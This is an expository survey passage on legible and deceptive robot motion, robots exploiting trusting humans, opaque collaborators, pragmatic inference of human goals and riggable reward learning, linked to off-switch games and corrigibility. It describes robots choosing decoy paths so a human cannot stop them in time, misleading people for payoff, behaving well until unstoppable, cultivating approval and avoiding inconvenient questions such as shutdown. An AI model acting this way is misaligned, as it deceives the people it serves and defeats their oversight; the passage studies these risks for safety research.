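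$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G).$$

Here $V_G(X)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $X$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is her initial probability for that goal. A goal looks likely if going there by way of $Q$ costs little more than going there directly. The legibility score is the average probability that she gives the true goal, $G^*$, over the whole movement, with a weight $f(t)$ that counts the early part more:

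$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}.$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the two properties come apart. A robot's hand starts 40 cm short of two objects, which stand 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right of its centre line. It is reaching for the right-hand one. The observer thinks both are equally likely and counts each centimetre of path as a cost of 0.2. Her probability for the right-hand object then depends only on how much further away the left-hand one is:

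$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2\,(d_{\text{left}} - d_{\text{right}})}}.$$

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right-hand object and 25 cm from the other, so she gives the right-hand object a 71 per cent chance of being the goal. If the hand first swings out to the right, the distances are 20.6 and 32 cm, and she gives it 91 per cent. The swing is more legible because it is less predictable. An observer who already knew the goal would consider the swing less than half as likely as the straight path.

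Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with 432 people recruited online. Some of them watched a video of a dot, a robot arm or a human arm reaching for one of two objects, and stopped it when they thought they knew which one. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small. Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The predictable path matched better for the dot and the human arm, but not for the robot arm. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot arm to move, each described a different path.

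In an experiment with 320 people, exaggerating the dot's path made the robot's goal easier to read, until the benefit levelled off. In a follow-up, people who saw the most extreme path were less confident of the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. A robot that exaggerates too much could therefore lead someone to stop it.

### Reversing the objective

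Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, turn the legibility objective round. Their robot chooses the path that makes the true goal look as unlikely as possible throughout the movement:

$$\min_{\xi} \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\,dt.$$

With two objects, this is the same as making the wrong one look as likely as possible, so the hand swings towards the decoy and turns away late. The same model can also produce an ambiguous path that keeps the two goals about equally likely, and one that alternates between suggesting each goal.

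Six volunteers who drew their own deceptive paths also used the decoy in about two thirds of cases. Dragan and colleagues recruited 360 people for a comparison, in which the decoy path fooled more viewers than the ambiguous or alternating paths. The decoy also worked with a real robot arm, partly because viewers explained away the evidence. One viewer decided that a jerk in one direction was the arm adjusting itself to move in the other.

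### Time left to press

If the observer in the two-object example has a switch that stops the robot, she needs to know where the hand is going early enough to use it. The last column shows how much time remains before the hand arrives once she is 80 per cent sure that it is going for the right-hand object. These times assume that the hand moves at 20 cm per second.

| Path to the right-hand object | Length | Her probability for that object, halfway across | Time left when she is 80% sure |
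|---|---|---|---|
| Swings right (legible) | 45.6 cm | 91% | 1.4 s |
| Straight (predictable) | 41.2 cm | 71% | 0.7 s |
| Up the middle (ambiguous) | 42.4 cm | 50% | 0.6 s |
| Swings left (deceptive) | 57 cm | 9% | 0.4 s |

A human who needs half a second to react can stop every reach except the deceptive one. If she needs a full second, only the legible path leaves her enough time. Some paths therefore make the switch useless even though the robot hasn't disabled it or refused an order.

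The robot's preferred path depends on the payoffs. Suppose taking the right-hand object has the same values and odds as the action in the running example, and the human doesn't care what happens to the other object. If she needs a second to react, the straight path amounts to acting at once, which is worth 2. The legible path amounts to waiting for her decision, which is worth 6 minus the loss from arriving a fifth of a second later. So a robot that shares her payoff will take the legible path unless the delay reduces that payoff by more than 4.

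In the original game, a robot with a fixed goal had a reason to talk the human out of pressing the switch. It has the same reason to move so that she can't recognize its goal in time to switch it off. It prefers the straight path if she needs a second to react, and the deceptive one if she needs only half a second.

### The plates on the table

Dragan and colleagues instructed their robot to deceive, but Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, found that a robot can mislead people without being instructed to, if it pursues its own payoff and can predict how a human learns from its actions.

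In their two-player game, the robot and the human act at the same time in each round, and each maximises a payoff of its own, $R_r$ or $R_h$. The parameters $\theta_r$ and $\theta_h$ describe what each of them cares about. The robot knows both. The human knows only $\theta_h$ and has a belief *b* about $\theta_r$, which she updates as she watches the robot. This reverses the off-switch game, where the robot is the one that has to learn a goal. The robot's best plan depends on how it models her:

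- If it treats her as already informed, it acts as though she knew $\theta_r$ and never tries to use her uncertainty.
- If it treats her as teachable at will, it assumes that it can make her believe any value of $\theta_r$ it likes.
- If it treats her as rational, it assumes that she knows it takes her beliefs into account.
- If it treats her as trusting, it assumes that she learns from its actions but takes them at face value.

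The trusting human chooses her actions by solving

$$\max_{u_h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\left[R_h\big(u_r^{N}(\theta),\, u_h\big)\right],$$

where $u_r^{N}(\theta)$ is what a robot with parameter θ would do if she already knew θ. A rational human would replace it with what such a robot would do knowing that she is unsure.

In this model, the robot communicates even though it isn't rewarded for communicating. The human's next action depends on her belief, which depends on what the robot has just done. Each robot action therefore affects both the task and her later help, and the robot will accept a worse result on the task now if the change in her belief is worth more. The new belief doesn't have to be true. A trusting human can be exploited because she doesn't ask what the robot would gain from her believing it.

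Losey and Sadigh illustrate this with two rounds of setting a table. In each round, the robot and the human can bring up to two plates each, though never both at once. At the end, both receive 1 for every plate on the table. Carrying *u* plates in a round lowers the carrier's payoff by $\theta u^2$, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the human.

| How the robot models her | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
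|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already informed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Teachable at will | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, very unsure of $\theta_r$ | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, fairly sure that $\theta_r$ is low | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

The trick with the trusting human works as follows.

1. For an honest robot, a second plate in the same round adds 1 and costs an extra 3θ. It brings two plates if θ is below 1/3 and only one if θ is between 1/3 and 1.
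2. When the human sees a single plate, she therefore concludes that $\theta_r$ lies between 1/3 and 1. If she began by considering all values up to 1.5 equally likely, her average estimate is now 2/3.
3. Since carrying seems to be hard for the robot, she brings the next two plates herself.
4. The real value is 0.2. The robot has gained 0.4, she has lost 2, and the table has three plates on it instead of four.

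### Pulling the wrong way

Such communicative behaviour can also help both sides. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a human pushing a table towards a goal, each trying to save effort. The true $\theta_r$ was about 5, but the human started with an estimate of about 0.1, so she greatly underestimated how much effort mattered to the robot. A robot that modelled her as trusting first pulled the table away from the goal. Her estimate rose towards the true value, and she took over the pushing. Both she and the robot did better than when the robot treated her as informed or as teachable at will. However, the pull also falsely suggested that the robot had no interest in the goal. When the simulated human didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull could leave the robot worse off than the alternatives.

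Ten volunteers then balanced a simulated pendulum five times with a robot that always helped and five times with one that began by tipping the pendulum over. They put in significantly more effort with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. Keeping it upright was in fact part of the robot's objective, which also rewarded getting them involved. Their confidence that they understood the objective fell only from 5.45 to 5.05, which was not a significant difference. On average, then, the second robot misled the volunteers without their noticing, though this was one small study of a harmless task.

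Losey and Sadigh programmed the tipping by hand, so it doesn't show that a robot would discover the move on its own. The robot's own optimisation did produce the single plate and the backward pull, in games where the two payoffs differed. The reaching motions are an intermediate case. The designers wrote legibility or deception into the robot's objective but didn't tell it to exaggerate, and exaggeration turned out to be the best way to achieve either.

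Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes that her group had so far rewarded communication directly, but that it should really emerge from solving the interaction well. She describes a case close to this, in which a simulated car received a higher reward if a human driver crossed an intersection before it did. The car started to back up, which in effect signaled the driver to go. Legibility that has to emerge this way will appear only where it increases the robot's reward, whereas a designer who rewards legibility directly gets it regardless of the robot's other rewards.

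### When the payoff is shared

In the plate game, a shared payoff removes the incentive to mislead. If both players received the sum of the two payoffs, the honest plan would yield 6.4 and the trick 4.8. But a robot that shares the human's payoff may still have no reason to inform her. As with asking permission, giving her time to object gains little once the robot is nearly sure of her answer, so even a small loss from delay can make the straight path better.

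Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, study this problem in games where the human and the robot have the same payoffs. In one game, they move together along a line, with a block worth 1 at position 0 and a block worth 2 at position 2. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. A capable robot can move either way, while a confused one can move only towards the nearer block. The human at first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable, and she changes her mind gradually. Under the best plan, both kinds of robot move towards the nearer block whatever she does, so she can't tell which kind she is working with.

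In their simulations, such opaque behaviour was optimal more often when the game had fewer steps or the human learned slowly. In very short games, it could be optimal even if the human learned as fast as possible. Showing her what the robot can do takes time, and there may be too little time left to use what she has learned.

Sagheb and colleagues also ran two studies with 43 participants in total. People scored higher with opaque robots than with transparent ones and liked the two about equally. But the comparison favoured opacity, because the tasks were short, the model had already found opacity to be optimal in them, and the transparent robot received an extra reward for revealing itself. The payoff also left out any value a person might place on knowing what the robot can do. If she would want to stop a capable robot but not a confused one, an opaque robot would give her no way to tell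 which it was.

### When she allows for strategy

A rational human knows why the robot might bring only one plate. Bringing one and leaving the rest to her is worth 3 − θ to the robot, and bringing all four is worth 4 − 8θ, so every robot with θ between 1/7 and 1 would bring one. If she started with the wide range of possible values, her average estimate of θ after seeing one plate is 4/7, compared with the trusting human's 2/3. That is still above 1/3, so she carries the remaining plates and loses as much as the trusting human. She avoids this loss only if she was fairly confident from the start that carrying was easy for the robot. Her average estimate is then 0.22, so she does not carry the plates, while a trusting human with the same initial confidence reaches 0.43 and does.

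The same holds for a decision about shutdown. Suppose one robot in ten has a harmful objective, and a harmful robot can behave well until nobody can stop it. A trusting human sees good behaviour and concludes that the robot is safe. A rational human knows that both kinds would behave well at first, so she still puts the chance that it is harmful at 10 per cent. If a good robot is worth 10 to her and a harmful one loses 50, letting the robot run is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so she lets it run, even though she knows it may be pretending. If the loss is 100, letting it run is worth −1, and harmful robots can no longer all avoid shutdown by behaving well. Knowing about the pretence keeps her beliefs accurate, but it protects her only when her other evidence, or the size of the possible loss, gives her enough reason to shut the robot down.

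People do not always suspect that a robot tricked them on purpose. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before a robot arm reached it. After two straightforward practice rounds, the arm used the decoy path. Seven players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way.

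### When they meet again

If a robot always points to the wrong one of two objects, people can soon work out its goal by assuming the opposite. Dragan and colleagues tested this over six rounds and showed people the true goal after each one. The decoy path fooled everyone in the first round but had lost much of its effect by the sixth.

The robot could still benefit from deception over repeated rounds, though. If it gains 1 whenever the human guesses wrong and loses 1 whenever she guesses right, its best strategy is to lie at random half the time, so that she can't infer its goal from its movements. A robot that lied in the first round and then mixed lies with movements that revealed its goal caused more wrong guesses over the six rounds than one that always lied or one that stayed ambiguous. People still tended to believe it in the last round.

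In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had drivers share simulated roads with an autonomous car 36 times, and the drivers adapted in a similar way. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the human down and avoiding collisions, so its objective differed from the driver's, and it found its own ways to make drivers yield. By the end, the 45 online participants let it go first less often than at the start, and 10 people using a steering wheel and pedals got further along the road. The car was designed on the assumption that people would always respond in the same way. In later studies with 11 and 20 participants, robots that predicted how people would adapt were better at maintaining their influence over more than 25 encounters. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb,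 Mun and colleagues (2022) had already found that making a robot's actions harder to anticipate helps it keep influencing people.

Being caught in a deception can also cause a robot to lose the trust of people whose cooperation it needs later. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm teased people with scripted tricks, repeatedly whisking away a toy ice cream cone. Participants enjoyed this more than a plain handover, but they rated the robot as less reliable, less ethical and less safe. Trust also fell after the trick in the bottle game. It seemed to fall further among players who thought the trick was intentional, although 12 people are too few to be sure. If that pattern holds, the risk of losing trust would be the weakest deterrent against deception that looks accidental.

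Repetition also helps people only if they find out the robot's true goal. Participants in the six-round experiment saw it every time. A human who stops a robot halfway may never learn its goal, and one who lets it finish something irreversible may not get a chance to use what she learned.

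## Block building with a human who teaches

The trusting human in the plate game loses because she takes the robot's actions at face value. A robot can make the same mistake about her actions. She may then be unable to correct the robot, however clearly she acts, because what it learns from an action depends on why it assumes she chose that action.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad, and she can't tell it otherwise. The paper compares two robots that see her take the same actions, including doing nothing on her second turn. The first robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe. It fails to work out that she wants soup, and the meal goes wrong. The second assumes she chooses her actions partly to inform it. It reasons that she would have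 added spinach if she wanted salad and concludes that she wants soup, so they make soup.

The first kind of robot is called literal and the second pragmatic. The pragmatic robot expects a pedagogic human, who chooses her actions partly to teach the robot her goal. She does this because they share a payoff and the robot can help her more if it knows her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that a human's best strategy in an assistance game is not always to act as she would alone. Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the human and robot cook the right meal when there are four possible recipes and the human is noisily rational with β = 5. A pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot succeed 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a human who acts as if alone and a literal robot.

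### Two shapes from four blocks

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) study a smaller task in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. The human wants one of two four-block shapes, and only she knows which. Both shapes begin the same way, so the robot can't tell from her first block which one she wants. The robot places the second block on top of the first, which also suits both shapes.

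Each player now has one block left. The low shape needs both blocks at the side of the stack, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement adds 1 to the shared payoff, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

| Human's block, then robot's | She wants the low shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
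| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Lazarski and Fisac build up the robot's reasoning as a ladder of four player models:

1. The solo human places blocks as if she were working alone.
2. The literal robot assumes that it is watching the solo human.
3. The pedagogic human predicts how the literal robot will respond to each placement and chooses accordingly.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching the pedagogic human.

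Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real task. The other three are models that it uses to interpret what the real human does.

### What a literal robot can't learn

Let *b* be the robot's initial probability that the human wants the low shape. Suppose she wants it and places her block at the side.

A solo human who wanted the low shape would always do this. One who wanted the tall shape could start at the side or on top, so she would choose the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, the literal robot's probability for the low shape becomes

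$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

The robot's probability for the low shape can't go above this limit, because the calculation already assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If *b* is 0.2, the limit is 1/3. The robot puts its own block at the side only if this probability is above one half, which requires *b* to be above 1/3.

Below that value, a human who wants the low shape gets the tall one whatever she does. If she places her block at the side, the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot is sure she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term.

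A similar limit applies whenever a best action for the human's real goal is also a best action for another goal. If her real goal has *k* best actions, all of which are also among the *m* best actions for a single rival goal, the limit is *mb*/(*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)).

### How a pragmatic robot gets past the limit

A human who wanted the tall shape and worked alone would have no reason to prefer one placement to the other. The pedagogic human has a reason, because the literal robot she imagines sometimes picks the worse response. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and this robot is noisily rational with β = 1. If she places her block on top, the robot completes the tall shape 88 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent if she places it at the side. Her expected payoffs are 1.76 for the top and 1.32 for the side, so she chooses the top. If she wants the low shape, they are −0.24 for the top and 0.68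 for the side, so she chooses the side.

Each placement now indicates one shape. A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side concludes that the human wants the low shape and completes that shape by putting its own block there too. If the human is perfectly rational, this works from any starting belief that doesn't rule out either shape.

This code depends on the imagined literal robot making mistakes. If it made none and *b* were below 1/3, it would complete the tall shape after either placement, and she would have no reason to choose the top. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a perfectly rational human acts on even a tiny advantage. They also describe the code as a focal point, a convention people settle on because it stands out. But Fisac and colleagues had warned that such conventions may not be unique, and the game with two private numbers also had two equally good plans.

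Lazarski and Fisac tested their results by computing the robot's beliefs for many starting points and levels of human rationality, without human participants. At *b* = 0.01, the literal robot can't assign the low shape a probability above 2 per cent, while the pragmatic robot's probability approaches 100 per cent as the human becomes more rational.

How rational the human must be depends heavily on *b*. With the imagined literal robot's β at 1 and *b* at 0.2, their formulas give the pragmatic robot 71 per cent if it assumes that her β is 5, and 95 per cent if it assumes 10. When *b* falls to 0.01, it must assume a β of about 270 just to pass 50 per cent. Choosing the top when she wants the tall shape is then better by only 0.017, so only a human who almost never errs would choose it reliably.

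For the method to work in one step, every goal must have a best action that isn't also best for another goal, and using that action must not reduce the payoff. Lazarski and Fisac call such games action-separable. They prove that the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot are then an optimal policy pair, because their payoff is the same as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Checking whether a game qualifies takes about as long as planning with a known goal. Adding a third possible shape would break the condition here, because two placements can't single out three goals. Lazarski and Fisac leave such cases to later work.

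### When she isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can mistake an ordinary action for a lesson. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that knows pavement is fine to walk on and watches a person walk to learn whether grass is off limits. If grass is fine too, a teacher walks on it to show this, while someone who isn't teaching may take either route. When that person happens to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot wrongly becomes confident that grass is forbidden, whereas a literal robot draws a weaker conclusion.

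Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the human and robot share a payoff, a robot that wrongly expects the human to teach does at least as badly as one that fails to expect teaching from a human who does teach.

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so with her it does at least as well as a literal robot.
2. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so with that robot she does at least as well as a human who doesn't teach.
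3. The literal robot is the best response to a human who doesn't teach, so with her it does at least as well as a pragmatic robot.

In the block task with *b* = 0.2 and a human who makes no mistakes, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Robot | Human teaches | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 2 | 1.2 |
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The figure of 1.2 arises because a human who wants the tall shape but isn't teaching starts at the side half the time and then gets the low shape. On average, the pragmatic robot does better only if more than half of people teach. At *b* = 0.01, about 98 per cent would have to teach.

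People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to cross a grid where they lost points for stepping on tiles of certain colours. Half knew that another person would watch and learn from them. These teachers took detours across several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them.

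Milli and Dragan had both kinds of robot work out from these recorded paths which colours were safe. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

Part of the explanation is that only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach fit the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent. It still did better than the literal robot in the simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

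Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted the teachers better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that such a model may gain most of its accuracy on actions that reveal the goal anyway, and be less accurate on the ambiguous ones, where the robot needs accuracy.

### Do people teach while they work?

The teachers in the grid experiment knew that someone would learn from their paths, but in *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) the experimenters told pairs of people only to cooperate. The 80 pairs moved coloured blocks towards a goal that only one member of each pair knew. When the informed player's first move was useful, it tended to rule out more rival goals than a randomly chosen useful move. So people seem to teach to some extent without being asked.

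Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found in simulated cooking tasks that the human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumption about it. Averaged over four robots with different assumptions, an error-free human who taught got the right recipe 94 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one who acted as if alone. Their pilot study with 12 people was more favourable to the pragmatic robot, which expects to be taught. It succeeded significantly more often than a literal robot when there were five possible recipes, though not when there were fewer, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. However, the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught.

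These results give some support to Milli and Dragan's proposal to make robots easier to teach, rather than have them rely on subtle assumptions about the teacher. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing between the two assumptions by fitting a model of human behaviour to recordings of five people building houses in Minecraft, then training an assistant to work with that model. If the assistant built walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other excess blocks. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. The human models that produced the best assistants were slightly worse at predicting individual moves than some alternatives, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning about predictive accuracy.

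### Average success and control

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control because it responds more strongly to what she does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In the block task, a human with a pragmatic robot can always get either shape by choosing the right placement. With a literal robot and *b* below 1/3, she cannot get the low shape.

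This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's theorem, which is about average payoffs. The averages in the table also assume that the robot's starting belief is right. Suppose the robot gives the low shape a probability of 0.2, but half of people want it. With people who don't teach, the literal robot then averages 1 and the pragmatic robot 1.5. The pragmatic robot does better with these people whenever more than a third of them want the low shape. So the choice between the robots depends on whether designers trust their model of how people act more than their estimate of what people want.

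Control also gives people something to learn. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the low one can start on top next time, whereas someone who wanted the low shape and has a literal robot can't improve the result by acting differently. But Lazarski and Fisac haven't tested whether people learn to use this control.

### Steering without a switch

In this task, the human corrects the robot by steering it with ordinary actions. Lazarski's thesis *One Step to Alignment* (2026), which preceded the paper, describes the robot as "corrigible by design: responsive to correction". Being responsive to correction is a much weaker requirement than the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set. The task has no off switch, so it doesn't show whether the robot would accept shutdown or try to prevent it. The closest thing to a stop signal is the human putting a block far away from the others. Lazarski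 and Fisac exclude this move from their analysis, but they expect that it would usually make a robot lose confidence and choose not to act.

The robot also can't pass its turn, which is partly why the literal robot goes wrong. At *b* = 0.2, after the human places a block at the side, the robot expects 1.33 from putting its own block on top. If it could let her place the last block herself, it would expect 2, so it would wait unless the delay reduced that by more than 0.67. In Kumar and Steyvers's experiment, human helpers passed on more than 40 per cent of their first moves.

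The pragmatic robot is certain which shape she wants, so, as in the off-switch game, it has nothing to gain by waiting. This certainty does no harm if she is teaching. But if she acts as if alone, then at *b* = 0.2 there is a 40 per cent chance that she wants the tall shape and starts at the side. In that case, the robot is certain that she wants the low shape and completes it without letting her check.

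A robot that was unsure whether the human was teaching would have more reason to wait. If it thought both possibilities equally likely, a block at the side would raise its probability for the low shape from 0.2 to 0.5. Either placement would then be worth 1, and letting her finish would be worth 2. Milli and Dragan found that allowing for both possibilities didn't improve their robots' guesses about real teachers, but those robots had to guess and couldn't hand the decision back to the human.

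## Learning an objective from answers the robot can change

In the block task, the human knows from the start which shape she wants, and the robot can't change that, so her placement is evidence about a fixed fact. A press in the off-switch game is also evidence about a fixed fact, because the value of the action doesn't depend on her answer. But a designer can also write a rule that makes her answer decide what the robot counts as good, such as "pursue whatever goal the human names at noon". Under such a rule, a robot that can change her answer gains by getting her to name the goal that is easiest to achieve.

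Even very simple systems can have this incentive. The article *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for letting users in once they have given the right password. The bot can message users to ask for the password, and it earns the most reward by using those messages to tell every user what the password is.

### Asking now or cultivating a yes

In the running example, an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which. Suppose the robot can ask for her decision now, or first spend time making her more permissive, for example by showing her only its successes. Influencing her this way lowers the payoff by 1. Afterwards she allows every good action and nine in ten bad ones.

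| | Ask now | Cultivate first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she lets the robot carry on | 60% | 96% |
| Payoff if her answer is evidence about a fixed value | 6 | 1.4 |
| Payoff if a yes makes the action count as +10 | 6 | 8.6 |

If an action's value is fixed, cultivating the human only gets more bad actions approved. If her answer sets the value, the extra approvals are worth 3.6 to the robot, so it will cultivate her whenever it has to give up less than 3.6 to do so. If one answer settled 30 such actions, the robot would give up as much as 108 to make a yes more likely.

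Judged by her original wishes, she is worse off either way. If she favoured the action, she gets 9 instead of 10, and if she opposed it, she loses 10 on average instead of losing nothing. This happens even though the robot always asks her and would stop if she said no.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of robots that learn an objective while acting on it. The robot doesn't know which environment $\mu$ it is in, but it has prior probabilities $\xi$ over the possible environments. After $n$ actions and observations it has a complete history, $h_n$. A reward function $R$ gives every complete history a score. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$.

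This definition is deliberately loose. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an article introducing the paper, points out that it even covers a robot that writes an objective on the ground and then reads it back. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define two properties a good process should have.

A process is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives probabilities for reward functions in each environment, such that

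$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The robot's history then matters only for what it reveals about which environment the robot is in.

A process is riggable if the robot can push the expected result in a direction it chooses. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h_n$. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expected average

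$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the robot could follow. Otherwise it is riggable.

In the worked example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to satisfy as an objective. Becoming a banker yields 10 if banking is the child's objective, while becoming a doctor yields 1 if medicine is. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

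| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | 50% | 50% | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | 50% | 50% | No | Yes |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Yes | Yes |

When the parents agree, the child can learn from either one which kind of world this is. When they answer independently, the child can't raise the chance of hearing "banker" by choosing which parent to ask. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", that choice decides the career, so no fact about that world determines the objective. In the last row, the child picks a career by picking a parent.

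Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a policy can't change which environment the robot started in. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the uninfluenceable process may have odd objectives, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's in the example of the independent parents.

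Unriggability alone therefore gives limited protection. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot plays white or black at chess, and it normally earns a reward of 1 for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, "white should win" and "black should win" are equally likely to become its objective, so the process is unriggable. The robot still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

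### Worse by every objective

A robot that can rig its learning may choose an action that scores worse than another under every candidate objective. Suppose the child in the last row must give up 1 to ask the mother, whichever career is right. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9, and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks her. But asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function alone: 10 instead of 9 under the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. The child still asks the mother because the choice of parent also determines which reward function is used to score the result.

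Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every candidate objective. Not every riggable process leads to such a loss, but each would under some relabelling of its reward functions.

Their remedy is for the designer to choose a default policy and have the robot pursue the objective it would have learned by following that policy, even if it acts differently. For example, a robot told to pursue whatever objective is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own objective and put it in the envelope. If the robot is instead told to pursue the objective the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, changing the note doesn't change its objective.

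Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money one step north of the robot, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and the robot lost 0.1 for each step. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as the correct objective. A standard robot that asked nobody weighted the two objectives equally.

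| Parents' answers | What the standard robot does | Payoff by its own count | Payoff by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard robot already knows what the mother will say but makes the trip to get her answer on record. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows the answer would be inconvenient. A robot that expects to hear "stop" has the same reason not to ask about shutdown.

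In the cultivation example, the counterfactual objective would be the answer the human would have given if the robot had asked at once. Cultivating her would then lose 1 and gain nothing. But the robot has to work out that answer, which becomes hard once it has influenced her for some other reason. The designers must also define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, a problem that Armstrong and colleagues leave open.

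The remedy also conflicts with one purpose of corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but designers who want to correct a robot's objective later usually want that ability. They can fix in advance which answers count, but then they must get much more right before they switch the robot on.

A robot that cannot influence which objective it learns can still have reason to harm the people around it. One reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined a learning process that always concludes that the robot should maximise its teacher's smiles. The process is unriggable because nothing the robot does changes the conclusion, but the robot still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

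### Why a correct Bayesian can't steer its own belief

Suppose a robot gives the hypothesis *H* that the action is good some probability, and it is about to hear the human say yes or no. The rules of probability require that

$$P(H) = P(H \mid \text{yes})\,P(\text{yes}) + P(H \mid \text{no})\,P(\text{no}).$$

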